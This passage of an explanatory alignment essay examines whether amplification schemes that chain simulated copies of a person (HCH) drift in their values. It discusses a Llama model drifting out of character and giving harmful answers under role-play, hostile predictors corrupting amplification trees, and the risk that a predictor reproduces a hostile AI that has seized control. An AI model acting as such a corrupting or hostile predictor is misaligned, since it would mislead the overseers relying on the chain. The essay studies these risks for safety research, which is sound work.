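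Starting each copy fresh would therefore give limited protection, because the latest message each copy receives is the notes from earlier in the chain. Notes that read like a confession, or that repeatedly include questions about what the reader really is, could push every new copy out of character. Ko and Geiping cite a 2024 study in which a Llama model that talked to itself drifted significantly within eight rounds.

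Imitating Hugh is also difficult because he would be one more role for the model, and Lu and colleagues conclude that training ties models only loosely even to the Assistant character, which developers train at length. When the researchers asked models to be lawyers or economists, they usually took the part while still describing themselves as AI systems. When pushed away from the Assistant end of the axis, they took on the role completely, and Qwen, as an economist, claimed to have been born in São Paulo. A simulated Hugh near the Assistant end may be an assistant doing an impression of Hugh. Further away he may be more convincing, but models there also gave harmful answers more often, depending on the role. For example, the demon gave harmful answers more often than the angel, though both were about equally far from the Assistant.

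Lu and colleagues reduced the drift by activation capping. If h is the activation at some layer, v the axis and τ a threshold, they replace h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h lies along the axis. Above the threshold nothing changes, and below it the formula adds back the shortfall. This cut harmful responses to prompts that exploit role-playing by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. It holds a model close to the Assistant, though. To hold one close to Hugh, a developer would need a direction that represents Hugh, and would have to compute it from the model's own impression of him.

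### Asking the real Hugh

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed keeping the imitation accurate with a system that maintains many hypotheses about how the person behaves. If all the plausible hypotheses predict the same answer, the system uses it. Otherwise, it asks the real person and discards the hypotheses that were wrong. In her theoretical model, the system asks less often as it learns.

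In a chain of fresh copies, each copy gets only a question and some notes, so the real Hugh can take any copy's place for a day, even the millionth's, without having lived through the earlier days.

Kosoy's guarantee is for a model that is not feasible to run, and she said that iterated amplification would need its own analysis. The guarantee also requires at least one of the hypotheses to be right or nearly right. If they all give Hugh the average person's view of hens, they agree, so nobody asks him. The method also corrects only errors in imitating Hugh, so if a trap argument would convince the real Hugh, asking him confirms the error.

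Asking could also take a great deal of human time. Christiano had described a related scheme that compares a million predictors and tests them against real people wherever they disagree. Yudkowsky imagined a tree that exchanges a quadrillion messages, which a hostile predictor could corrupt by altering one in a million. Such a predictor gives nearly the same probabilities as an honest one, so each real answer barely counts as evidence against it. He estimated that excluding such predictors could take 14 million samples, each a day of a person's work. That is about 38,000 years for one Hugh, so the developer would have to recruit other people, with other values. Christiano thought a small number of samples per bad predictor would be enough under plausible assumptions, though he had become pessimistic about very large collections of predictors for other reasons.

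Kosoy's own main worry was that the model could sometimes imitate a hostile AI instead of Hugh. A model that predicts what Hugh will write over the next two weeks is predicting real events, and in a few possible futures a hostile AI seizes control during those weeks and writes the answer itself. An accurate predictor gives those futures their proper probability, so it will occasionally produce the hostile AI's answer. She reasoned that this risk is proportional to the rate at which such takeovers might happen, multiplied by the amount of amplification. If the chance of a takeover were 1% a year, it would be about 0.04% in any two weeks, but a chain of 1,000 such predictions would have about a 32% chance of including at least one that came from the hostile AI, and every later copy would then read that AI's notes.

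Asking Hugh doesn't remove this risk, because the predictor is not mistaken about him. Kosoy at first thought the risk could be overcome, then decided it was more serious, partly because a takeover would probably be much more likely by the time anyone could deploy such a system. She also suggested simulating a group of people, perhaps the whole community of AI safety researchers, so that the copies would not all think alike, but advised against including the whole world, since hostile AI would probably get in that way.

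## Would a simulated chain drift more than ordinary human reflection?

A perfect imitation of Hugh could still fall for a trap argument or get stuck in an attractor, but so could Hugh. In ordinary reflection, people also repeat each other's framings and adopt each other's bad arguments, and they don't treat this as a reason to stop reflecting. So whether drift counts against HCH depends on how much it drifts compared with the human reflection it would replace.

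### The argument that we would fail too

Kosoy, who proposed asking the real Hugh whenever the model is unsure, made this comparison in reply to the attractor argument. Her subject was research on AI alignment, and she reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Suppose there is a solution that people could plausibly come up with.
2. A sufficiently reliable imitation of those people, with more time, would come up with it too.
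3. So if the imitation is bound to reach a bad solution or a strange attractor, the people's own research is bound to fail in the same way.

She thought this was the strongest argument for methods based on imitation. If a long chain of copies would end up with a warped view of hens, so would Hugh, and an objection that applies to all human thinking is no reason to prefer one human method to another.

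The argument is only comparative. It doesn't show that human reflection ends anywhere good, so it won't reassure someone who distrusts both.

It also assumes that Hugh would think for as long as the chain does. Suppose an argument that could trap him turns up on average once every million days of thinking. If he reflects daily for 50 years, he has about a 2% chance of meeting it, while a chain of a million days has a 63% chance. A developer could make the comparison fair by stopping the chain after 50 years of simulated days, but then the simulation's only benefit would be saving time.

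Kosoy listed other ways the argument could fail. Reliable imitation might be much harder than some method that refers to values directly, since an imitator can't tell which features of a person matter. The imitation might also start too late to be useful, or a hostile AI might get into it. Finally, the imitation might differ from ordinary research in some important way, and her critic pressed her on this last point.

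### One mind, short notes and a required answer

The critic who made the attractor argument agreed that an ordinary life can also have probable attractors, since each day's state of mind shapes the next. He saw three main differences in HCH: every member has the same psychology, very little information passes between members compared with what a person passes to their future self, and each member is supposed to produce an answer, whereas nobody expects one from a person's state of mind at the end of a day.

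He expected the shared psychology to make attractors stranger, longer-lasting and reachable from more starting points. He expected the limits on messages to push the results away from what people normally think. He also thought these problems had fairly obvious solutions for faithful imitations of people, but would be harder to solve in iterated amplification.

Kosoy replied that the participants can decide what counts as an answer. The first copy could receive the question "What are the most useful thoughts I can come up with in n rounds?" Each copy asks the next the same question with n − 1 rounds and improves on the reply, and the copy with one round left writes down whatever he has. With a million rounds of two weeks each, the chain does about 38,000 years of thinking, and no copy has to reach a final conclusion.

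This nearly removes the difference between a simulated chain and ordinary reflection. The pressure returns only at the end, if someone wants a number for a powerful AI to act on. But the real Hugh also has to act before he has finished thinking, for example when he decides whether to buy eggs.

She proposed longer rounds to address the problem of short notes. A copy with two weeks could spend one learning what earlier copies found and the other adding to it. He would lose any intuitions that his predecessors couldn't put into words, but she thought that would be the only additional loss.

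The time each copy spends reading earlier work may grow with the chain, however. Suppose that Hugh can learn in one week what took 50 weeks to work out. A copy with two weeks can then absorb at most 100 weeks of earlier work, about two years, before reading takes up all his time. The chain can't get past that point, however long it runs, unless the copies find shorter ways to explain their results. Rounds of a year would raise the limit to 50 years of work, but a developer who trains the model on real examples would then need examples of people working for a year. Human researchers face the same problem and manage it by specializing and by writing better textbooks. Copies arranged in a tree could also divide up the reading, which a single chain doesn't allow.

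Kosoy's remedy for the shared psychology was to simulate a group, whose members might talk to each other on a forum. Suppose that one thoughtful person in five has a character that makes them fall for a particular argument whenever they meet it. A chain of one person then has a 20% chance of being vulnerable throughout. If nine people decide by majority, and their weaknesses are independent, the chance that most of them are vulnerable is only about 2%. Using a group therefore answers much of the critic's complaint that HCH depends on philosophical luck, meaning that it has to start with a person whose outlook happens not to block progress.

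The gain is smaller if the members resemble each other, as the AI safety researchers she had in mind probably do. The members also influence one another, and in the simulations by Navarro and colleagues a convinced minority of 5% persuaded most of the others. Each round starts with the same people, while a real community gains members who grew up after the old arguments. Using a group also means that the conclusion is no longer simply what Hugh would think.

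### Deliberation without competition

Even if a simulated chain does as well as Hugh would, his own long reflection might go badly, though Christiano is fairly optimistic that it would not. Yudkowsky argued in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* that amplification works only if the thing being amplified can already become very smart in the limit. Christiano's comments on that text say he is confident that people can, because he expects even those with little time to reach good enough answers eventually.

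Christiano wants society to have some of the isolation that a simulated chain has. He argues that competition pushes people to become whatever wins fights and to adopt whichever ideologies spread best. If two rivals had trustworthy AI systems to earn money and defend them, they could take their time working out what they want, then tell the systems how to use the influence they had gained. Christiano admits that competition is also an important check on people's thinking and that removing it scares him. Without it, a group could spend enormous resources on a project that nobody really likes, and the only remedy would be to wait for someone to notice.

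Wei Dai doubted that people would notice. He suggested that sound habits of thought came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely because societies that had them conquered others or lived better. Without that pressure, he thought, societies can slide back quickly, and nobody knows how to prevent it. He proposed two mechanisms:

- People use their beliefs partly as signals, as they use clothes, so standards of reasoning can drift at random in the way that fashions do.
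- New technology, such as cable news and social media, disrupts old standards without anyone intending it.

Christiano saw little evidence for permanent backsliding. Dai conceded that direct evidence would be hard to get, since nobody can observe the far future, but said he was already seeing severe backsliding. He said people in local policy debates now judged arguments by the speaker's race or sex. An acquaintance he had trusted with much of his money had feared for his life because he was going to get a COVID vaccine.

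Dai guessed that bad deliberation would destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that mistakes the wisest people alive could avoid would destroy about 10%, and that harder ones would destroy another 10%. He thought competition might prevent half of the first kind but few of the second, which would save about 5% of the total value. Neither derived these numbers from data. The two disagree mainly about how often people eventually abandon a bad idea, and Dai asked Christiano what mechanism would make people do so.

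A chain of Hughs is better protected than a society against both of Dai's mechanisms, because the copies have nobody to impress and get no new technology unless they invent it. But a commenter in the same discussion pointed out that the wish to impress others motivates much of people's thinking, so it is hard to predict how well the copies would think without it.

Competition is also a poor test of values. A farmer who gives his hens more room may lose business to one who keeps them in cages, but that is not evidence of how much the hens' suffering matters. Competition can expose a false belief about what hens eat, because a farmer who holds it loses his flock. So Dai's worry applies more clearly to a chain's reasoning about facts than to its values, although a chain that reasons badly about facts will also apply its values badly.

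### Cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that ordinary human culture has already gone off course. In *Our Big Oops*, he compares culture to a car that stays on the road only if the driver steers well enough for its speed. In his view, natural selection does the steering, and it needs many different cultures under strong pressure. According to *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of a talk he gave in 2024, he draws on biology, where he thinks evolution between species matters more than evolution within them.

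Three hundred years ago, the world had hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures, and when one adopted harmful customs, its neighbours soon replaced it. The world's population doubled only about every thousand years, so customs had time to adapt. Now the world economy doubles in less than twenty years, most elites share one culture, and cultures hardly ever die. Hanson expects customs that are hard for individuals to change, such as those affecting how many children people have, to become steadily worse at keeping societies going.

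He describes two kinds of drift that can also occur in a chain. Some customs wander at random, as views do when nothing holds them in place. Others return to a human nature that cultural selection had moved people away from, much as a chain of learners returns to its members' prior. On this account, modern society has come to resemble a chain of copies, with little variety or outside correction. If so, Kosoy's comparison becomes easier for a simulated chain to pass, but only because the standard is low.

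However, Hanson's drift differs from value drift. He judges customs by whether they help a society survive, and the changes he attributes to relaxed selection include more democracy and leisure and less war. Many people would count these as improvements, even after learning that they had made their society less likely to survive.

His remedies, such as splitting the world into many small, isolated cultures, would be hard to carry out in real life. Variety is much easier to produce in a simulation, where a developer could run 100,000 separate chains. But the chains would not be subject to anything like the natural selection that acted on peasant cultures. Choosing the views that spread best would favor trap arguments, and choosing the most common conclusion would preserve the biases that all the copies share.

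### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill are more hopeful about human deliberation. Both have promoted a "long reflection", which MacAskill describes in *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, as a stable period, safe from calamity, in which people debate what the most flourishing society would be. In an interview quoted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), he suggests that perhaps 10 billion people could work on such questions for 10,000 years. That is 10¹⁴ person-years, more than two billion times as much thinking as in Kosoy's chain of a million rounds, although her chain would run for nearly four times as long.

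Ord bases his optimism on history. In *The Long Reflection*, Ord (2020) says that it can be hard to tell from one year to the next whether things are getting better, but that persecution and intolerance have clearly declined over the centuries, and that concern for animals in the meat industry is very recent. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai (2026) also rests his main hope on this long and, to him, mysterious progress, though he thinks people are too easy to manipulate and too bad at philosophy for more thinking time alone to be enough. In the discussion under that post, Ord largely agreed with Dai and argued that if people first remove the traps that humanity could get stuck in, and then give the process enough time, they should succeed.

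It is uncertain how much this record supports a simulated chain, partly because the chain has far more handovers. Three thousand years contain about 120 generations of 25 years, but about 78,000 rounds of two weeks. If random errors are the same size at each handover and nothing corrects them, the chain would drift about 26 times as far. Hugh probably understands his own notes better than a child understands its parents, but his errors would have to be about 26 times smaller to make up the difference.

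The causes of moral progress matter too. One commenter under Dai's post argued that better morals became easier and more rewarding, since machines reduced the demand for slaves and television increased the rewards for public kindness. MacAskill's example of a moral error fits this argument. He says Aristotle justified slavery by claiming that some people could have good lives only if others were slaves. A chain of Aristotles might have refined that argument for a thousand years without ever seeing machines do the work of slaves. If Aristotle could visit a rich country without slaves, he might well see his change of view as learning, since the visit would refute one of his premises.

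The record has a further weakness as evidence, because the people who judge it to be progress were shaped by it. Another commenter suggested treating it as a warning sign if almost everyone comes to hold values that people in 2026 would hate. He then pointed out that past civilizations applying the same rule would have locked in the belief that wives must obey their husbands. Ordinary history might therefore count as value drift under this definition, which depends on whether the people at the start of a chain would accept the result.

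Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, attacked the plan itself. The forum thread *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes his main objections. He argues that small changes add up within decades to changes that people could undo only at enormous cost, so preventing such changes for centuries would take something like a world government. He also argues that people would get used to a static world and come to see it as ideal, and that the period might go on forever if a small group could veto ending it. Ord calls this a straw man. He and MacAskill want to delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, and to let other changes continue.

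The objection that people could get used to a static world describes a kind of value drift, in which the conditions of the reflection change what they want. Fresh copies don't get used to it, since each starts with Hugh's original feelings about being cut off from the world, but they could still pick up a dislike of finishing from the notes.

Ord is also cautious about adding a formal structure to human reflection, because people made their past progress without one and it might make them more likely to get stuck. HCH is about as formal a structure as anyone has proposed, and an error in its rules would affect every copy.

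### Comparing the three

| | A chain of copies of Hugh | Hugh with a very long life | A real society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | One outlook, or a fixed few if the chain imitates a group | One outlook, which changes with age | Billions of outlooks, with new people in each generation |
| Memory | Whatever the notes contain | Everything he hasn't forgotten, including hunches he can't explain | Books, institutions and skills that people teach in person |
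| Feedback from the world | Only what the simulation provides | Constant, but through one person's life | Constant, including the failure of whole policies |
| Ability to start over | Complete, from any saved day | None | Partial, since children learn afresh but history runs once |

A chain is not clearly worse on diversity than one long-lived person. Hugh at 900 would probably be unlike Hugh at 40, but nobody else would be there to notice the change. The chain's main disadvantage compared with him is memory, though longer rounds reduce that disadvantage. Compared with a society, the chain also lacks other people and events that prove it wrong, and none of Kosoy's answers fully replaces these. There is no direct evidence about a long-lived Hugh, since no one has lived much past 120.

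The chain's one large advantage over ordinary human reflection is that someone outside can rerun it. A developer who suspects the wording of the notes on day 400 can change it and run the later days again. No one can do this with a society that dropped a good argument for a century, to test whether different wording would have saved the argument. But the developer first has to suspect day 400, and in a chain of a million days there are few clues about where to look.

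## What theory or experiment could settle the question?

A developer who doesn't know which of a million days of deliberation to inspect would like a proof that none of them goes badly wrong. Nobody has one, but theorists have worked out parts of what it would have to show. Experiments could supply some of the facts about people that the proof needs, and could detect drift directly if it is common.

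### Knowing whatever the parts know

A trap argument or an attractor can do harm because nobody in the tree notices its effect. Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* describes a property that would prevent this. A question-answering system is universal if it is better informed than any computation simple enough to compare with it, including computations that arise among its own members. Christiano thinks a large enough group of people will select for ideas that spread well, and that this selection may produce something with beliefs of its own. He wants the group to know whatever that something knows.

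You find out what the system believes by asking it, but you can use any reasonable interpretation to work out what another computation C believes. For instance, you might assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its moves that it expects Black to win a certain line. Christiano doesn't define "reasonable", except to require that the interpretation not do the hard work itself.

Now take a judge, and write 𝔼[X] for the judge's expectation of some quantity X. Let 𝔼¹ be the system's expectations and 𝔼² those of C. From the judge's point of view, the system dominates C if

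𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every bounded X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of expectations. Suppose X is the number of hens out of 100 that would give up a meal for a larger cage. The judge learns that the tree expects 60, while a theory popular with some of its members implies 90. If the tree dominates the theory, the judge should expect about 60. A universal system dominates every C, but it may use somewhat more resources than C does.

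If C tries to trick a universal system, the judge doesn't expect the trick to work, because the system would know about it. Christiano accepts that this is weaker than knowing the trick will fail. He has also sketched how a universal tree could screen its own work. The tree looks for the best argument that an answer came from a corrupted process, decides whether that argument is right, repeats the check three times and takes the majority verdict. Voting suits this check because "Is there a problem?" has only two answers.

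It is less clear what universality would guarantee about values. X has to be something the judge can have an expectation about, and how much a hen's suffering matters may not qualify. Hugh's verdict after ten more years of thinking about hens does qualify, so a judge could trust a universal tree's estimate of it. But that verdict could be the result of drift.

Christiano also discussed a computation that exploits a predictable flaw in the system's reasoning, such as a habit of overlooking certain consequences. He said a universal system would know about the flaw, so if it kept reasoning that way, it would in some sense endorse doing so. When the question is moral, whether that counts as endorsement is close to the point in dispute. Hugh may know that vivid stories sway him and still be swayed, and few people would call that endorsement.

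Universality also depends on the judge. If Hugh knows something the tree doesn't, the tree is not universal from his point of view. This is a problem for the small messages Christiano proposed as a defence against manipulation, because Hugh has know-how he can use only on long texts. Christiano suggested judging the tree from a less informed point of view, such as that of someone who knows little chemistry, and thought people should be fairly happy if that person expected the AI to do well. A commenter thought the sensible default was to distrust a judge who knows less than you do. The worry is greater for values, because a Hugh who has only ever read six words at a time has never read a novel and can't tell what he is missing.

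### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

HCH can have several fixed points, and computer scientists have studied a cleaner version of the same problem. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines an oracle that answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?", where M can consult the same oracle. A program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts causes no contradiction, because the oracle can answer at random when the probability is exactly p, as J did for the Hugh who always contradicted it.

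Such an oracle always exists, but there may be more than one. Programs that use the oracle to choose their best moves in a game will play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing alone. Every equilibrium of the game has a matching oracle. If two drivers need to choose the same side of the road, the game has three equilibria: both drive on the left, both drive on the right, or each tosses a fair coin. So even perfectly rational members would not give HCH a unique answer.

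The alignment researcher Abram Demski used a limited version of these oracles to model HCH. An unlimited oracle is too powerful to represent people, because it can report the result of any computation, however long. A bounded reflective oracle limits how long each program runs and how many further calls it can set off, just as a developer might give each copy of Hugh an hour and a fixed number of helpers. HCH is then a bounded-oracle computation that starts with a simulated person. The copies in HCH could also carry out any bounded-oracle program by hand, passing each call to another copy.

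The theorems hold for any program in Hugh's place, so we can't use the model to learn about his values. Recent results mostly concern prediction. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) shows that an ideal predictor with a reflective oracle can learn a rule that covers only part of what it sees. For example, it can learn that every second bit of a sequence repeats the bit before, even if the other bits follow no pattern. It could therefore learn how Hugh answers yes-or-no questions even if an adversary chose the questions.

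The guarantee limits the predictor's total error, and the limit rises with the length of the rule. If the rule fixes every answer and takes 100 bits to describe, then, ignoring a constant, the predictor can give Hugh's actual answer a probability below 1/1,000 at most ten times. The guarantee doesn't limit when those failures happen, and a description of Hugh would be vastly longer than 100 bits.

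### Trusting a later self

Demski compared HCH with logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner's opinions about mathematical and logical statements should improve with more thinking. *Logical Induction* (2016) treats these opinions as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if someone proves it, so a price of 70 cents represents a 70% probability. The main requirement is that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk.

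Any market that meets this requirement has a property called no expected net update. If ℙₙ(φ) is the probability given to a statement φ on day n, and f(n) is some later day, then

ℙₙ(φ) ≈ 𝔼ₙ[ℙ_f(n)(φ)].

The probability a reasoner gives a claim today should equal the average probability they expect to give it later. If Hugh expects a month of study to convince him that hens feel pain, he should be convinced now.

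A reasoner can expect its later probability for a statement to equal its current one and still not trust its later judgment. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives the example of a reasoner that is 50% sure of φ but expects to become certain of φ if φ is false, and certain that φ is false if φ is true. Its expected later probability is still 50%, but it expects to end up certain of the wrong answer. Logical inductors, the reasoners that meet the market requirement, therefore also need a self-trust theorem, which they have. Roughly, when a logical inductor learns that it will later give a statement a probability above p, it gives that statement a probability of at least p now.

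HCH has no such theorem by default. A logical inductor improves over time because it gives more weight to strategies that have done well. Every copy of Hugh comes from the same moment, and consulting HCH gives HCH again, so there is no sequence of better and better opinions to trust. Nothing guarantees that a tree of eleven levels is wiser than a tree of ten. Demski pointed to a combination in which a reasoner learns how best to use a bounded oracle. It draws on the post *bounded oracle induction*, which rebuilds logical induction from bounded reflective oracles. He hoped that HCH might also gain self-trust under a plausible assumption about people, such as that human deliberation eventually notices and repairs any inconsistency that a simple betting strategy could exploit.

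A commenter objected that logical induction and deliberation improve opinions in different ways. Logical induction works by trial and error, so it succeeds in the end. Before then, strategies with their own aims can gain influence by predicting well and then misuse it a limited number of times. A careful deliberator might suppress such strategies, though nobody knows whether deliberation works. Demski replied that good deliberation also involves weighing hypotheses by their success, and that the market requirement is a useful standard even if nobody runs the market.

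The theorems would still be hard to apply to values. They concern statements that a proof might settle, and no proof will show how much a hen's suffering matters. They also hold only in the long run, and the bounds on how long that takes are poor. However, the property of no expected net update suggests a practical test. If Hugh can predict which way a long chain will move his view of hens, and he doesn't want to move that way now, he probably expects the chain to distort his view.

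### When a repeated process has one endpoint

Self-trust doesn't show that a process will end in the same place wherever it starts. The standard condition for this is contraction. Let J and K be two ways of answering questions, and let d(J, K) be the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of answers to the same question. As before, R[J] is how Hugh answers when he can consult J. R is a contraction if

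d(R[J], R[K]) ≤ c · d(J, K)

for all J and K, where c is a fixed number below 1. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees exactly one J that satisfies J = R[J], and after n rounds every starting point is within cⁿ of it. When Hugh answered from his own judgment half the time and consulted three copies the other half, c was 3/4, so 20 rounds would bring any starting point within about 0.3% of the endpoint.

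A rough bound shows what this requires of Hugh. Suppose he asks k questions, and let s be the most that changing one reply can alter the probabilities of his final answers, including through his later questions. If we swap the replies one at a time from J's to K's, each swap changes his answer by at most s · d(J, K). Therefore

d(R[J], R[K]) ≤ k · s · d(J, K),

and with ten questions the condition holds if s is below 1/10. This matches the contagion threshold for bad arguments.

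The contraction condition is demanding, because helpers are not much use if their replies can hardly change anything. In the chess example, a single "yes" settles the answer, so s is 1, but the tree still gives the right answer because every line of play ends. So a process can have a single endpoint without being a contraction, and the most useful trees may be the ones that don't meet the condition.

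Chains meet the condition more easily because k is 1. If every copy has at least a 5% chance of ignoring the notes and starting over, the starting point makes a difference of less than 1% after 100 handovers. But the notes will then contain only about 20 days of work on average.

Contraction makes the outcome stable, but not necessarily correct. A Hugh who answers 1/4 whatever anyone tells him satisfies the condition with c = 0. In a more realistic example, Jang, Min and colleagues (*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, 2026) had groups of six language-model agents play Korean citizens and debate policy questions for three rounds. On six of seven questions, groups ended with similar opinions whether they began unanimous for one side, evenly split, or unanimous for the other. On five of the seven, the real Korean public's opinion lay outside the range of the groups' final opinions.

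The condition would also limit the effect of imperfect imitation, much as a pull back towards Hugh limits the drift from a constant bias. If the imitation's answers differ from Hugh's by at most ε, the endpoint moves by at most ε/(1 − c).

Applying the theorem requires knowing how far any possible message could move Hugh, but experiments mostly measure how far typical messages move typical people. A trap argument moves nearly every copy of Hugh who reads it, so s would be close to 1. Assuming that a tree of Hughs is a contraction therefore comes close to assuming that there are no trap arguments.

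### A study with people

Researchers could test the main claims without a full theory. They could recruit 240 people and ask them questions such as how much a hen's suffering counts and which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants would answer after one day of thought, then again after six weeks in which they read, argue and think as much as they like. The six-week answers may be wrong, but they are the nearest practical measure of what the participants would conclude with more time.

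Researchers first need to know how much people's answers vary for no particular reason. They could use the method of *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), whose participants answered the same kidney questions in ten sessions over two weeks, with only the order changed. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, people rated the same six moral dilemmas twice, about a week apart. On average, 49% gave a different rating the second time and 14% crossed the midpoint of the scale. A chain that reverses 14% of its participants' opinions may therefore have had no effect. The study would need about 240 chains of each kind to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 24% reversal rate from a 14% one.

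Each participant's one-day answer and reasons then become the starting notes for chains of 1, 4, 16 and 64 one-hour turns. In the trees, each person above the bottom level asks three questions, and there are two, three or four levels, with 4, 13 or 40 people. The 64-turn chains alone would take 15,360 hours, which is about two years of work at the pace of Ought's experiments. The design would vary four further things:

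- **Who continues the chain.** In one-person chains, the participant returns every week and works only from the notes. People remember their earlier turns, which copies of Hugh wouldn't, so a second version could use strangers whose first answers were similar. Mixed chains use strangers with different views, who try to work out what the first person would conclude.
- **Wording.** Some chains start with "How much less does a hen's suffering matter?" and others with "Does a hen's suffering matter as much as a person's?"
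- **A planted argument.** Researchers choose a bad argument that convinces many readers in a pilot study but that those readers reject once they see its flaw. They insert it at a random turn. Other chains receive a sound argument that is equally surprising.
- **Contact with others.** Some participants think alone for the same number of hours, and others merely answer the questions again.

Jang and colleagues show why the last comparison matters. Between 35% and 50% of their main model's agents changed sides during a debate. But in five of the six models tested, agents who saw only their own earlier turns ended in nearly the same place as those who debated. Just asking the survey question again changed 16% of the main model's answers. A one-line reminder of an agent's starting position sharply reduced movement, so the study should also run some chains with the original answer in the notes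 and some without it.

Mixed chains may do better on facts and worse on preserving one person's values. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), discussion between language models improved their judgment on estimation, forecasting and two other tasks with checkable answers, provided the models came from different families. The proposed study should therefore include questions about both facts and values, because a chain could become more accurate about what hens feel while moving away from what its first member cares about.

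At the end, the original participants each read several unlabelled conclusions, including their own six-week answer, the result of their own chain and the result of someone else's. They choose the one that best expresses what they would think on reflection, once before reading the reasons, once after, and again a few weeks later, when any effect of clever writing may have faded. The researchers can combine these choices with the other tests of preservation, such as agreement between different wordings.

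| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Longer chains come closer to the six-week answers, and participants prefer them to their own one-day answers | Christiano's expectation that people with little time each can reach good answers together |
| All wordings lead to the same answer, but it is far from the six-week answers | An attractor, or a bias that copies share |
| The gap between wordings grows with length | Sensitivity to accidents of phrasing |
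| Chains return to the one-day answers | A strong pull towards first reactions, with little drift and little learning |
| The bad argument survives as often as the sound one | The fear of trap arguments |
| One-person chains move further from the six-week answers than mixed chains do | Kosoy's proposal to simulate a group |

None of these results would be conclusive. A sceptic could say that six weeks of reflection led people to the same mistakes as the chains, so agreement between them shows little. A defender could blame a failed chain on poor instructions, though that reply would be weaker if people who believe in the method wrote the instructions and the researchers finalized them before the study began.

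### How many clean runs are enough

Rare traps are harder to study than steady drift. If a trap appears in a fraction f of runs, the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest f that is still reasonably compatible with n clean runs:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20. If all 240 chains of one kind were clean, the true rate could still be as high as 1.25%. Ruling out a trap that occurs in 0.1% of runs takes about 3,000 clean runs, and ruling out one that occurs in one run in a million takes about three million.

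The runs also have to be as deep as the intended process. Suppose the researchers ran 3,000 chains of 64 turns and found no traps, and that a trap is equally likely at every turn. They would have 192,000 clean turns, so the rate could still be one trap per 64,000 turns. At that rate, a chain of a million turns would contain about 16 traps. To show that such a chain has less than a 5% chance of containing one, they would need about 58 million clean turns.

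The calculation assumes that the judges recognize traps, which is doubtful because trap arguments are persuasive. The planted arguments measure how often they do. If judges detect only 60 out of 100 planted arguments, the bound rises from 3/n to 5/n, and ruling out a 0.1% trap takes 5,000 runs. Natural traps may be harder to detect than planted ones, which would make even this bound too low. The bound also applies only to questions like those in the study, so it doesn't protect against someone who searches for a question that will make the tree fail.

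Language models can supply thousands of runs cheaply, but those runs are poor evidence about people. Jang and colleagues built agents from the records of 498 real respondents to a deliberative poll on two nuclear reactors, and the agents reproduced neither the panel's initial opinions nor how those opinions changed. But if a developer plans to use a model in Hugh's place, that model is the right thing to test, as long as the real Hugh judges the results.

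### From shallow trees to deep ones

Steady effects should be the easiest to extrapolate. In the model of gradual drift, with a shared shift of 0.1 points per handover and no pull back, 64 handovers produce a shift of 6.4 points and a spread of 8, so the shift is hard to detect in a single chain. It would be obvious in the average of 240 chains, which has an error of only about half a point. Researchers could test the extrapolation by, for example, using chains of up to 16 turns to forecast the 64-turn results and publishing the forecast before they run the longer chains.

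A contagion threshold is much easier to miss. In a tree with ten questions per person, a bad argument spreads if it convinces more than 10% of its readers. If it convinces 11%, the share of copies who believe it grows by about 10% per level. Over the three handovers of a four-level tree, a share of one in 10,000 becomes 1.3 in 10,000, a change that no affordable study could detect. Over 49 handovers, it reaches about one in 100. A study could still detect the danger by measuring the 11% directly, with many readers and one handover, but only for arguments the researchers already have.

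Deeper levels may also receive different questions. A copy near the top might read a question about hens, while one far below reads a question about the meaning of a word in somebody else's definition. Researchers can test part of this with few people, because a copy asks his first question before any replies arrive. Ten people are enough to follow the first questions down through ten levels, though following all the answers back up would take a billion.
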